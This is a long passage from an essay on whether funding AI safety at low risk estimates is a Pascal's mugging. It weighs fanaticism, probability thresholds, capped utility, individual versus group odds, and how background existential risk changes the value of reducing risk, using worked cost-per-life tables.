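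People often misjudge small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one in a million chance. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one without any risk. If people treat 1% as zero, their sense that one in a trillion doesn't matter is only weak evidence that it doesn't. It is still some evidence, because some of them might still reject fanatical gambles after thinking carefully about the numbers.

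Wilkinson's further arguments do not depend on expected value theory, and one of them concerns scale. Suppose no prize is large enough to make a one in a trillion chance of it better than certainly saving 1,000 lives. If some prize could make such a chance better than certainly saving one life, then making every outcome 1,000 times as good at the same odds would change the ranking, even though the two choices have the same structure. If no prize could, even the smallest certain benefit is at least as good as a one in a trillion chance of any prize. Somewhere between one in a trillion and certainty, there must then be two almost identical probabilities such that the most trivial benefit at the higher one is at least as good as any benefit, however great, at the lower one.

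Another argument, which Beckstead and Thomas set in a distant galaxy and Wilkinson in ancient Egypt, concerns events that nobody can affect. Suppose one action has a good chance of creating an enormous number of happy lives, and another has a tiny chance of creating a few. The first is plainly better. Now suppose that a distant galaxy will also contain a few happy lives, but only in the cases where the first action would succeed. Counting both places, the first action offers a slightly lower chance of some happy lives existing and a far larger number if they do. A timid person sometimes refuses such trades, so their choice here depends on how things go in a galaxy that neither action can influence.

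These are serious problems, but Russell shows that the galaxy argument also leads to conclusions we should reject. It relies on separability, the principle that if one gamble is better than another, it remains better when the same distant events are added to both. Let W be the St Petersburg gamble, with prizes of 2 lives, 4 lives, 8 lives and so on. Let X and Y be gambles with the same odds but one life fewer in each prize, so that they pay 1, 3, 7 and so on. W is clearly better than either. By separability, two copies of W, one here and one in the distant galaxy, are better than X here and Y there.

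But the results can be linked by one extra coin toss. If the coin lands heads, X produces one life and Y produces one life fewer than twice W's prize. If it lands tails, they swap. X and Y each still have the right odds, and together they always produce twice W's prize. Two copies of W would then have to be better than X and Y together, even though both pairs produce the same number of lives in every case. That is impossible, so either separability is false or something matters besides the number of happy lives.

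Fanatics can adopt a narrower principle, such as one that applies only to gambles with finitely many outcomes. Russell agrees that restricted versions can save the arguments, but he finds all the resulting positions very strange and says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, replies that the premises can be justified despite these objections.

### Ignoring small probabilities

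In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The naturalist Buffon later proposed a cut-off of one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die on a given day. The philosopher Bradley Monton, who revived the approach in 2019, suggested about one in two quadrillion, which is 200 billion times smaller. Balfour's pint has a one in a quadrillion chance of saving humanity. That is above Monton's threshold, so Pascal would still have to buy it.

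Monton sets a threshold partly because people live only once. Maximising expected value works well over many repetitions, but nobody lives long enough to see a fanatical gamble succeed. Wilkinson answers that the state of the world depends on countless people's choices, so humanity as a whole has the repetitions that an individual lacks. This answer works for separate gambles, such as many donors backing unrelated medical research, but less well for a single existential risk. If an AI catastrophe was never going to happen, all the donations meant to prevent it fail together.

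Any threshold also makes the verdict depend on how people describe the outcomes. Ten years of happy life could unfold in trillions of slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, and ignoring them all would mean treating the ten years as worthless. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the best and worst ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. This solves the problem of description, but the rule still treats a probability just above the threshold of saving one life as at least as good as a probability just below it of saving 10⁸⁰ lives.

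Thresholds can also lead people into trades that are certain to leave them worse off. Suppose someone ignores probabilities below one in 1,000 and has a ticket that, if a fair coin lands heads, gives a one in 900 chance of saving a billion lives. Before the toss, the chance of success is one in 1,800, so they ignore it and pay a small fee to swap the ticket for one that saves a single life if the coin lands heads. If it does, the original ticket's chance rises to one in 900, which is above their threshold, so they pay a second fee to swap back. They end up with the ticket they started with and have paid two fees. If the coin lands tails, both tickets are worthless and they have paid one fee for nothing. They could foresee this and refuse the first trade, but only by giving weight to a probability below their threshold.

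The rule creates a related problem for groups. If each donor's chance of preventing a disaster is just below the threshold, the rule gives none of them a reason to act, even though 10,000 of them together might be very likely to succeed.

### Capping value

The other main way to avoid fanaticism is to bound utility, the number that people multiply by probability. On this view, larger outcomes are always better, but their utility approaches a ceiling. Near the ceiling, making the prize larger adds almost no utility, so a very small chance of it can't be worth much, whatever the stranger promises.

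The effect on the case for AI safety depends on how high the ceiling is. Suppose utility rises in step with the number of lives at first and levels off at the equivalent of a trillion lives. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ and 10⁵² lives are then worth about the same, and cutting the risk by one millionth of a percentage point is worth 10,000 lives instead of 100 million. At a risk of 0.1%, a hundredth of Ord's estimate, Greaves and MacAskill's programme would still do as much good per $100 as saving one life, 40 times what nets achieve. Without a ceiling, the programme would also beat nets at almost any lower risk, but with this one it would do less good than nets if the risk were below about 0.0025%, or one in 40,000.

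There is no obvious place to set the ceiling, and having one leads to strange conclusions when the stakes are far larger than everyday ones. Beckstead and Thomas compare two bets on a fair coin. One gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives 10⁸⁰ years on heads, and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years is close enough to the ceiling, the extra second outweighs all the extra years. A ceiling on how bad suffering can be is even harder to defend, because a billionth person in agony seems to make things as much worse as the first did.

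A ceiling on value doesn't rule out every long shot either. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia where historians are almost certain that the past was just as happy. Its citizens can give everyone a modest benefit, which helps if the historians are right, or give a few people a similar benefit that works only if a far-fetched conspiracy theory about a terrible past is true. If the past was good, the world is already near the ceiling, so helping everyone adds almost nothing. The citizens may therefore have to choose the benefit that depends on the conspiracy theory.

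The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suggests dropping the formula instead of repairing it. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), he argues that people managed without formal decision theory for most of history, and that it isn't irrational to set it aside when it leads to paradox. This avoids the awkward results above. But someone who sets the theory aside for huge values can no longer use Bostrom's multiplication to defend AI safety work, and needs another way to decide which unlikely disasters deserve money.

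### What else the argument would justify

An argument that supports AI safety spending at almost any level of risk also supports much else. If malaria nets could absorb unlimited money at the benchmark of $4,000 per life, spending the world's annual output of about $100 trillion on them would save 25 billion lives. With Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, spending the same amount to cut existential risk by 0.00025 percentage points would do as much good. With 10²⁴ future lives, a cut of 2.5 × 10⁻¹² percentage points would be enough.

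Expected-value reasoning about delaying AI gives equally extreme results. If AI would prevent every death, a one-year delay would lead to 62 million deaths, and at an AI risk of 0.1% no delay can save enough people alive today to make up for them. If we also count 10¹⁶ future lives, the delay only has to remove 1/160,000 of the risk to outweigh those deaths. A century-long ban, which would lead to about 6 billion deaths, would have to remove 1/1,600 of it. Balfour's stranger goes further and asks whether Pascal is prepared to commit murder if the expected values favour it.

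Part of the answer is practical, since a society that spent everything on AI safety would starve, and desperate or violent policies tend to create new dangers. But these reasons count against extreme sacrifice only when it is counterproductive, and many people think it would be wrong even if it worked.

Greaves and MacAskill distinguish between which outcome is best and what people must do. There may be a limit to how much people can be morally required to sacrifice, but they argue that rich societies are nowhere near it and should do much more for the far future. They also think that prohibitions on serious wrongs are close to absolute, and that there is nearly always another way to achieve a similar long-term good. For example, France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

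These limits are plausible, but they come from outside the expected value calculation and restrict what it can require in every cause, including AI safety. A government that accepts them can't set its AI budget from the number of future lives alone. It has to decide how much sacrifice is reasonable for a given reduction in risk, and that depends on whether AI risk is 10%, 1% or 0.1%.

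## Whether AI safety at one in a thousand is a bet on tiny probabilities

People who reject work on AI risk sometimes call it a Pascal's mugging, and the charge sounds more plausible when the risk estimate falls from 10% to 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%. None of these probabilities is tiny by the standards of the debate over fanaticism. Even 0.01% is 200 billion times Monton's threshold for ignoring a probability. But the expected value of a single donation or career depends on the chance that it prevents the catastrophe, which is much smaller than the chance of the catastrophe itself.

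### Precautions against one-in-a-million risks

Gregory Lewis (2022) argues in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* that working on a risk of one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 does not mean falling for Pascal's wager, as some people claim. A risk ten times lower makes the work ten times less promising, other things being equal, but that is no reason to dismiss it outright. Lewis proposes one in a million as a cautious dividing line for what counts as Pascalian. People routinely spend money and effort on risks between one in 1,000 and one in a million, and others usually call them prudent for it.

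Aviation is the main example of guarding against unlikely disasters. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failure causes a fatal crash in fewer than one in a million flights. Airlines still use aircraft that can land on one engine, and pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for one before each take-off. A pilot who skipped the training would probably never crash as a result, so each session reduces the chance of a crash by only a tiny amount. Engineers also inspect buildings whose chance of collapse may be about one in a million per year. Astronomers look for "planet killer" asteroids, although the chance of a collision with one is only about one in a million to one in 10 million per century.

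The aviation example is weaker than it looks. Airlines make millions of flights a year, so a rule that prevents one crash per million flights will almost certainly save people before long, whereas work on AI safety will prevent a catastrophe once or never. Asteroid defence is a closer match, because it will probably make no difference this century and most people are still glad that somebody does it.

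*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a 2025 defence of ignoring very small probabilities, points out that wearing a helmet or seatbelt requires almost no sacrifice. People who wear them therefore aren't committed to making a large sacrifice at the same odds.

Lewis does not apply the argument to probabilities such as 10⁻⁶⁰, and thinks 10⁻¹⁰ is already low enough to raise the worry about tiny probabilities. Lewis also accepts that people may be too cautious, and that slightly laxer airline safety might save enough money to justify an extra disaster or two a year. But that would only mean that the costs of the stricter safety exceed its expected benefits, which requires no special rule against small probabilities. The argument also does not show that reducing existential risk is the best thing a person can do if the probability of catastrophe is closer to that of a bridge collapse than to that of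 dying at Russian roulette.

Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, similarly argues that it is hard to find a view that rules out mainstream work on the long-term future without also ruling out seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. Kokotajlo still calls it naive to put preventing extinction above everything else if the chance of success is one in a quadrillion.

### God's coin

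Defenders of AI safety often reply that their cause can't be a Pascal's mugging because the risk is high. Elliott Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, argues that this reply relies on the wrong probability. Suppose everyone knows that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everybody to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make it land heads in return for your wallet. You think the stranger is almost certainly lying, but so many people would be affected that the offer has a high expected value. When you object that this sounds like a mugging, the stranger answers that hell is not improbable, since its probability is 50%.

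That answer shouldn't persuade anyone. The offer is a mugging because handing over your wallet is so unlikely to change the result, however likely hell is. By the same reasoning, knowing that AI risk is 10% or 0.1% doesn't settle whether a donation is a sensible bet or a mugging.

The level of AI risk still limits a person's chance of making the difference. If the risk is 0.1%, that chance is at most one in 1,000, however influential the person is.

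Thornley thinks the individual's chance is high, or at least high enough, because what happens with AI is still undecided and a typical reader is at most about four steps from presidents and the heads of AI companies. The reader can influence someone who influences someone else, and so on up to the leader. But the chance of persuading the leader also depends on the chance of success at each step. If each of four people has a 10% chance of persuading the next, the message gets through one time in 10,000, and at 1% each, one time in 100 million. The leader's changed decision must also prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened.

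One reader objected that the stranger in God's coin can only help or do nothing, whereas AI safety work can backfire. Thornley accepted that anyone entering the field should consider their chance of causing a catastrophe as well as of preventing one. This can matter as much as the dispute over the risk estimate. Someone with a ten in 10 million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a nine in 10 million chance of causing one has a net chance of only one in 10 million, a tenfold reduction.

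Another reader asked how large the chance must be to justify devoting a career to the problem, rather than just taking small precautions like wearing a seatbelt or buying insurance.

### One worker's chance, and one voter's

Suppose 10,000 people spend their careers on AI safety and together remove a tenth of the risk, with no chance of backfiring. Each gets an equal share of the credit. The last two columns count only the 8.2 billion people now alive and use GiveWell's figure of $5,500 per life saved by malaria nets.

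| AI risk | Chance that the group prevents a catastrophe | Each worker's share | Expected lives saved per worker | Donation to malaria nets that would save as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million | 8,200 | $45 million |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 820 | $4.5 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 82 | $450,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 8.2 | $45,000 |

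At a 10% risk, hardly anyone could do as much good by taking another job and giving money away as by working on AI safety. At 0.1%, doing as much good would take donations of about $11,000 a year for 40 years, which many professionals could afford, and at 0.01% only about $1,100 a year. So for someone who counts only present people, the case for a career in AI safety becomes weak somewhere around 0.1%. It weakens because paying for nets then does more good, and the calculation doesn't leave out any probability for being too small. The table gives averages, so the next person to join will achieve less than it shows if the most useful work is already under way.

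Voters act on similar odds of deciding an election. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) estimated the chance that one vote would decide the 2008 US presidential election, using forecasts from a week before it. They multiplied the chance that a voter's state would be necessary for victory by the chance that the state would be tied if it was necessary. The odds were about one in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, and one in 60 million for the average voter. In *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election*, Eric Neyman (2024) estimated one in 3 million for Pennsylvania, one in 6 million for a typical swing state and about one in 28 million for a random American vote.

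If AI risk is 1%, the safety worker is about as likely to make the difference as a Colorado voter was in 2008. At 0.1%, the worker's chance is three-fifths of the average 2008 voter's, and at 0.01% it is about a seventeenth.

But voting may take an hour, while a career takes about 80,000 hours. Campaign volunteering is a closer comparison because it takes more time than voting. *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, puts a volunteer's chance of swinging a US presidential election at between one in 100,000 and one in 10 million. By the essay's guess, a talented person who devoted their life to preventing a global catastrophe would have a chance only ten or a hundred times lower, or between one in a million and one in a billion, the same range as in the table. People may doubt that volunteering is worth the time,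 but according to the essay, nobody dismisses it simply because it combines a low probability with a high payoff.

Elections also differ from AI risk in how the stakes change as the probability falls. *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) quotes a short proof by Toby Ord that a vote's chance of being decisive can't be much lower than one divided by the number of voters. The proof assumes that the election isn't a foregone conclusion and that the forecast of the vote share has a single peak. With ten times as many voters, each vote is about a tenth as likely to decide the result, but the result affects ten times as many people, so the expected benefit stays roughly the same. When an estimate of AI risk falls tenfold, the number of people at stake doesn't rise to make up for it.

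### One person's act or the group's

Ignoring probabilities below a threshold can imply that the 10,000 workers should act as a group but that no individual worker should. If the threshold is one in a million and AI risk is 0.1%, each worker's chance of one in 100 million is below the threshold, but their combined chance of one in 10,000 is above it. The Overcoming Bias essay raises this objection with a group of 100 people and concludes that Pascal's mugging needs a better solution than a threshold.

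The choice of threshold also matters less than one might expect. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview with the philosopher Petra Kosonen, mentions that the mathematician Condorcet proposed one in 144,768. By that standard, the group's chance counts even at an AI risk of 0.01%, while the individual's doesn't count even at 10%. Every figure in the table is above Monton's much lower threshold. Under either threshold, the verdicts stay the same even if Ord's estimate is a hundred times too high.

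Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, sharpens the objection with the example of an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth unless somebody stops it. There are many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of success, but if enough of them fire, one will probably succeed. Each operator can avoid a small cost by not firing, but if they all ignore their tiny chance of success, the asteroid hits. If defenders of thresholds let people take account of what others do, AI safety donors can point to their combined chance of success, which isn't negligible. If they don't, their rule lets the asteroid hit. Kosonen concludes that in either case, ignoring small probabilities gives no good reason to abandon work on existential risk.

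A defender can accept the first option and add related risks together before applying the threshold. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* does this with seatbelts. Driving 500 miles carries about a one in a million risk of death, or about one in 500 million per mile. A driver who judged every mile separately might never wear a belt, even though the lifetime risk of dying in a crash is about one in 100. Similarly, a $10 donation might count as part of a worldwide effort costing $1 trillion. Once the best organisations had all the money they could use, the threshold would still let donors refuse to fund a weak researcher whose work cut the risk by one in 10²⁰, even if multiplying by 10²⁴ future people made the grant look better than malaria nets.

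Alternatively, a defender can deny that strangers' choices count. One commenter on that post argued that drivers control their own future journeys and can commit to a policy, but have almost no influence over humanity's strategy on existential risk. This is probably the better defence of thresholds, since it explains why people should wear seatbelts but doesn't oblige them to join a worldwide project. However, it still implies that each asteroid operator is right not to fire.

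A government that controls all the defence systems has no such excuse. Greaves and MacAskill also think the worry about fanaticism is stronger for individuals than for society. On their figures, a $10,000 donation cuts AI risk by only one in ten billion, and they doubt that many everyday decisions rely on odds that low. A threshold might therefore excuse a donor from supporting work that a government should still fund.

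If choices are added together, it is unclear which ones to include. If someone drives 250 miles and cycles 250 miles, and each risk is just below the threshold, should they wear a seatbelt and a helmet, or neither? Another commenter imagined 8 billion people who each accept a one in a million chance of agony to avoid a trivial inconvenience. About 8,000 of them suffer, and everyone agrees that this is worse than the inconvenience. The post's defender was inclined to say that they had all acted rationally and 8,000 were unlucky, but was more willing to add up the risks if each person's inconvenience protected somebody else. AI safety work likewise mostly protects people other than those who do it.

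Kosonen notes that if vast numbers of people pay the same mugger, their combined chance of a reward stays tiny, because the mugger either has magical powers or doesn't. Similarly, the combined chance that AI safety workers prevent a catastrophe can't exceed the risk of one. If that risk is 0.1%, their combined chance is at most one in 1,000, which is still large. At Thorstad's 10⁻¹⁰, even a perfect worldwide effort would have only a one in ten billion chance of preventing a catastrophe, so judging the workers as a group would no longer avoid the problem of tiny probabilities.

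Counting the whole group's impact also leaves the comparison with other causes unchanged. Some people think a donor's choice is evidence of what similar donors will do, so the donor should count all their donations when deciding. Neyman suspects that this applies equally to other uses of the money. If 10,000 safety workers achieve 10,000 times as much as one, then 10,000 people who fund malaria nets also achieve 10,000 times as much as one. Considering the group's chance addresses the objection that one worker's chance is too small to matter, but at a 0.1% risk, that worker's career still does about as much good as $450,000 spent on nets.

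### Measured and speculative probabilities

*Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred* (Gelman, King and Boscardin, 1998) showed that forecasting models can estimate the chance that a single vote decides a presidential election, even though this has never happened. The models use vote shares and polling errors from past elections, and a tie is a possible result within the same pattern. Neyman would be surprised if the Pennsylvania estimate were wrong by more than a factor of five.

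The safety worker's one in 100 million has no such support. The 0.1% is a published judgment divided by 100, and the share of the risk that the group removes is assumed for the example. One proposal therefore treats a small probability as Pascalian only if it lacks solid evidence. If astronomers could show from long observation that a new search had a one in a trillion chance of preventing extinction, we should take the figure at face value. A speculative one in a million deserves much less weight, because it could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

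This distrust has a good statistical basis. If a faulty bathroom scale shows 300 kilograms, we should conclude that the reading is far off. Similarly, the larger a project's claimed impact and the weaker the evidence for it, the more we should lower our estimate.

Distrust also protects people from manipulation. The blog post *against longtermism* (2020) warns that anyone willing to fiddle with the numbers could use reasoning about vast futures to defund any charitable cause. A commenter on the Overcoming Bias essay suggested asking for something a fraud would find hard to provide, such as solid achievements in mathematics or computer science. A donor can do this without calculating a probability.

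Doubt about an estimate often lowers it less than people expect. Suppose you think there is a 90% chance that the critics are right and AI risk is only one in a million, and a 10% chance that it is 1%. Your overall estimate should be slightly above 0.1%, because nearly all of the average comes from the 1% possibility. To bring it below 0.01%, you would have to be about 99% sure that the 1% figure is wrong. This estimate already accounts for your doubts, so dismissing it as speculative counts them twice.

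*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* asks whether philosophers who confidently dismiss AI risk think there is no risk worth mentioning or would ignore one they admit is not negligible. The post finds both positions unreasonable.

The averaging argument depends on giving the 1% figure a weight as high as 10%. With a weight of one in a million, as one might give a stranger's story, the figure would add only one in 100 million to the estimate. Thorstad would say that defenders must justify the higher weight with evidence. One source of evidence is how often grave warnings about new technologies have turned out to be right. This would give only a rough answer, but Pascal has no comparable record for claims of magical powers.

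Even people who accept the average may prefer known odds. In one experiment, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and another holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. A donor with this preference, called ambiguity aversion, might choose malaria nets over AI safety. Greaves and MacAskill regard the preference as irrational, but also argue that it needn't favour nets. Suppose you already stand to win $100 if a ball from the unknown urn is red. Adding a $100 bet on black from the same draw guarantees you $100, so a bet with unknown odds can reduce your overall uncertainty. Greaves and MacAskill see no reason to think that work on existential risk makes humanity's already very uncertain prospects more uncertain.

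Some people won't settle on a single figure. If they can say only that AI risk lies between 0.001% and 10%, the worker in the example saves between 0.8 and 8,200 people now alive. Giving $450,000 to malaria nets instead would save about 82, so the range doesn't show which choice is better. Greaves and MacAskill think no reasonable range is wide enough to undermine their case, but they also count future people.

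Voting for the good of the whole country also relies on a speculative number, so it differs less from AI safety than the quality of the polling data suggests. Neyman trusts the probability that a vote is decisive, but says that estimates of how much good the better candidate would do could be wrong by a factor of 100 and "may even have the wrong sign". For AI safety, the value of saving everyone now alive is comparatively clear, and the probability is the less reliable estimate. Expected value multiplies the two, so a hundredfold error in either one changes the result by the same factor.

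## Why high background risk lowers the value of reducing risk

Preventing an AI catastrophe is worth less when the background risk, the chance that something else destroys humanity, is high. If another catastrophe is likely to end humanity a century or two later, successful safety work adds only the lives lived in that time, far fewer than the 10¹⁶ or 10⁵² in Bostrom's calculations.

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* uses this point to challenge two beliefs that often go together. Existential risk pessimism is the view that existential risk this century is very high, for example 20%. The astronomical value thesis is the claim that the best available ways to reduce existential risk have astronomically high expected value. Thorstad argues that pessimism usually counts against the astronomical value thesis. Pessimism seems to support the thesis because people usually put more effort into likely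 dangers than unlikely ones.

### The simple model

Ord devised the basic model, and Tom Adamczewski developed it in *The expected value of the long-term future*, written under the name Thomas Sittler. The model assumes that every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of existential catastrophe, r. It also treats every existential catastrophe as extinction, so it is less suited to an AI takeover that leaves people alive.

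Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, this century and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose an action removes a fraction f of this century's risk and has no effect on later risk. Its value follows in three steps:

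1. The risk this century falls from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of surviving the century rises by fr.
2. Surviving the century is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r) ÷ r for the later ones, which adds up to v ÷ r.
3. The action is therefore worth fr × v ÷ r = fv.

Halving the risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. Halving a 20% risk raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries, so halving the risk is worth half a century. Halving a 2% risk raises the chance by only one point, but survival is then worth 50 centuries, so the value is still half a century.

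On this model, the astronomical value thesis is false, and pessimism does not support it. Even an action that removed all of this century's risk would be worth only v, the value of one century. An action that removed one trillionth of the risk would be worth a trillionth of that, or about a hundredth of a life if ten billion people live in each century. Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

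### Four ways to change the model

Comparing cuts of the same number of percentage points, rather than the same proportion, makes the pessimist's position worse. A pessimist might prefer this comparison because it may be much harder to halve a 20% risk than a 2% risk. But an absolute reduction of d is worth dv ÷ r (Thorstad writes fv ÷ r, using f for the size of the cut). Lowering the risk from 20% to 19% is therefore worth a twentieth of a century, while lowering it from 2% to 1% is worth half a century, because the more dangerous world has a tenth as much future to protect.

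Later centuries may be worth more than this one, with more people living better lives. With linear growth, the second century is worth 2v, the third 3v and so on. With quadratic growth, they are worth 4v and 9v. Thorstad also considers cubic growth, which might occur if people settled space in every direction at a steady speed. The table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, measured in centuries as valuable as this one.

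| Growth in value | Value of the action | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | fv | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | fv ÷ r | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Quadratic | fv(2 − r) ÷ r² | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | 5 million |
| Cubic | fv(r² − 6r + 6) ÷ r³ | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million | 75 billion |

Growth in the value of future centuries makes reducing risk more valuable at every level of risk, but the increase is far larger when the risk is low. Growth puts most of the value in distant centuries, which humanity is unlikely to reach if the risk stays at 20% per century. With quadratic growth, the same relative reduction is worth about 11,000 times as much at a risk of 0.2% as at 20%. The astronomical value thesis can then be true, but only if the risk is low.

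Exponential growth can make the value of reducing risk infinite if it outpaces the risk. Thorstad considers it implausible that such growth would last indefinitely. If income per person grew by 2.1% a year from today's $12,000, it would pass $10¹⁰⁰ within 110 centuries. Well-being also doesn't rise in proportion to wealth.

The remaining change is to suppose that an action today lowers the risk in every century. If value does not grow, this is worth

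f ÷ (1 − f) × v ÷ r

Removing all risk forever would have infinite value. But if the risk is 20% per century, removing a tenth of it in every century is worth only five-ninths of a century, and removing nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries. Removing all risk for the next N centuries is worth N centuries. Very few institutions last for centuries, so lowering risk for millions of years would be an extraordinary achievement, and for a pessimist even that might not have astronomical value.

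### Separating AI risk from later risk

In the simple model, r is both the danger that the action reduces and the danger that threatens every later century. A critic can think one of these estimates is too high without thinking the same of the other. Let a be AI risk this century and b the risk per later century from all causes, including AI systems that do not exist yet. The calculation below restates the simple model with r split in two:

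1. The action lowers the risk this century by fa.
2. Surviving the century is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − b) ÷ b for the later ones, or v ÷ b in total.
3. The action is therefore worth f × a × v ÷ b.

If a and b both equal r, the formula gives fv again. It leaves out the chance that something other than AI destroys humanity this century. On Ord's figures, including that chance would lower the result by about 7%.

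The table applies the formula to the hypothetical $10 billion programme that removes 1% of AI risk, assuming ten billion people live in each century. Lives saved include people who would otherwise never be born.

| Case | AI risk this century (a) | Risk per later century (b) | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 20% | 50 million | $200 |
| Only a is tenfold lower | 1% | 20% | 5 million | $2,000 |
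| Only b is tenfold lower | 10% | 2% | 500 million | $20 |
| Both are tenfold lower | 1% | 2% | 50 million | $200 |

So it matters which estimates the critics think are inflated. If only the AI estimate is ten times too high, the programme is worth a tenth as much. If every estimate of existential risk, now and for later centuries, is too high by the same factor, whether ten or a hundred, the programme's value does not change, provided it still removes 1% of AI risk.

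Thorstad observes that the two sides may have been arguing for their opponents, because higher estimates of existential risk make reducing it less valuable. Ord had made much the same point in *The Precipice*. But the point applies to the background risk b, not to the AI risk a. Showing only that AI is safer than people think therefore weakens the case for working on AI safety.

Many disagreements will fall in between. If AI accounts for half of the 20% risk in later centuries, a critic who divides every AI estimate by ten lowers a from 10% to 1% and b from 20% to 11%. The programme is then worth about 5.5 times less, not ten times less. On this model, the case for AI safety is weakened less if Thorstad is right about climate change, AI and engineered pandemics than if he is right about AI alone.

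With b at 20%, counting future people improves the programme's cost-effectiveness surprisingly little. The programme then saves lives more cheaply than malaria nets if AI risk is above about 0.36%, compared with 2.2% when only people alive today count. If the risk is a hundredth of Ord's figure, the programme costs $20,000 per life saved. The comparison also favours the programme, since it leaves out the later benefits of saving children from malaria.

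### Bostrom's billion years

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) looks for the same problem in published calculations. The three mistakes are considering the total risk over a vast period instead of the risk in each century, ignoring background risk, and ignoring how populations change.

Bostrom's claim that cutting risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves 10⁸ lives is an example of the first. It treats the cut as an extra 10⁻⁸ chance that humanity survives for a billion years, or ten million centuries. If the risk per century is a constant r, the chance of surviving that long is (1 − r) to the power of ten million. This reaches 10⁻⁸ only if r is below about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6), roughly a hundred thousand times lower than the 15–20% that many people in the field estimate for this century. A cut that sounds tiny could therefore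 require an enormous fall in risk, mostly in centuries that nobody alive today can control.

Commenting on *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Ord accepted the arithmetic but not the criticism. He argued that an action that reduces risk only has to get humanity through the present danger, because risk in later centuries can fall for other reasons. Bostrom's argument requires only some chance that it will. Ord gave one in a million as an example of a sufficient chance, and thought the true figure was much higher. The nautilus has survived for about 500 million years, so very low extinction rates do occur in nature.

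Ord is right that reducing risk now can be valuable even if it doesn't make later centuries safe. But its value still depends on the chance of surviving those centuries. If humanity had only a one in a million chance of surviving long enough to have 10¹⁶ descendants, the expected number from that possibility would be 10¹⁰, and Bostrom's risk reduction of one millionth of one percentage point would save an expected 100 lives instead of 100 million.

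### A $250 billion biosecurity programme

Thorstad recalculates a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie to account for background risk. They considered spending $250 billion to remove 1% of the risk of extinction from biological threats. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years with a population of ten billion, for a total of 10¹⁶ years of human life.

One of their three methods put the biological risk at between 0.005% and 0.014% per century. At the lower figure, removing 1% of the risk saves five billion years of life in expectation, at $50 each. At the higher figure, each year of life costs $18. Many governments would pay tens of thousands of dollars for a year of life, so the programme looks cheap. Both costs are also below Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities, about $100 per year of life.

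The estimate assumes that nothing else will destroy humanity during those million years. If the total risk is 20% per century, surviving this century gives humanity five more centuries on average, or 5 × 10¹² years of life, instead of 10,000 centuries. At the lower biological risk, the programme then saves 2.5 million years of life at a cost of $100,000 each.

| Calculation | Cost per year of life, total risk 20% per century | Cost per year of life, total risk 1% per century |
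|---|---|---|
| Original estimate, no background risk | $18–50 | $18–50 |
| With background risk, biological risk reduced in every century | $7,100–20,000 | $18–50 |
| With background risk, biological risk reduced in this century only | $35,000–100,000 | $1,800–5,000 |

The last row is the most realistic, because a programme today is unlikely to lower biological risk thousands of years from now. At a total risk of 1%, the programme would still pass many governments' tests but would cost at least 18 times as much as the charities. At 20%, it might fail some of those tests too.

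Ord thought a million years was a reasonable assumption because species typically last about that long. A one in 400 chance of lasting 500 million years, as the nautilus has, would by itself give humanity an expected 1.25 million years. Ord found the assumption that risk stays high more contentious. Another commenter asked why, and suggested that this was the main point of disagreement. The recalculation cannot settle it, but it shows that the original result depends on an unstated belief about risk in later centuries.

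The same correction greatly lowers Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI. With AI risk at 0.1% and humanity staying on Earth for a million years, they found that $100 spent on reducing that risk would save 4,000 times as many lives as $100 spent on malaria nets. If later risk is 20% per century, the same $100 saves 0.05 lives, only twice as many as nets. If later risk is 0.2% per century, it saves five lives, or 200 times as many. The case for reducing AI risk seemed secure even at a hundredth of Ord's estimate, but at that level its advantage over nets becomes small if other dangers remain high.

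### Can the risk really be constant?

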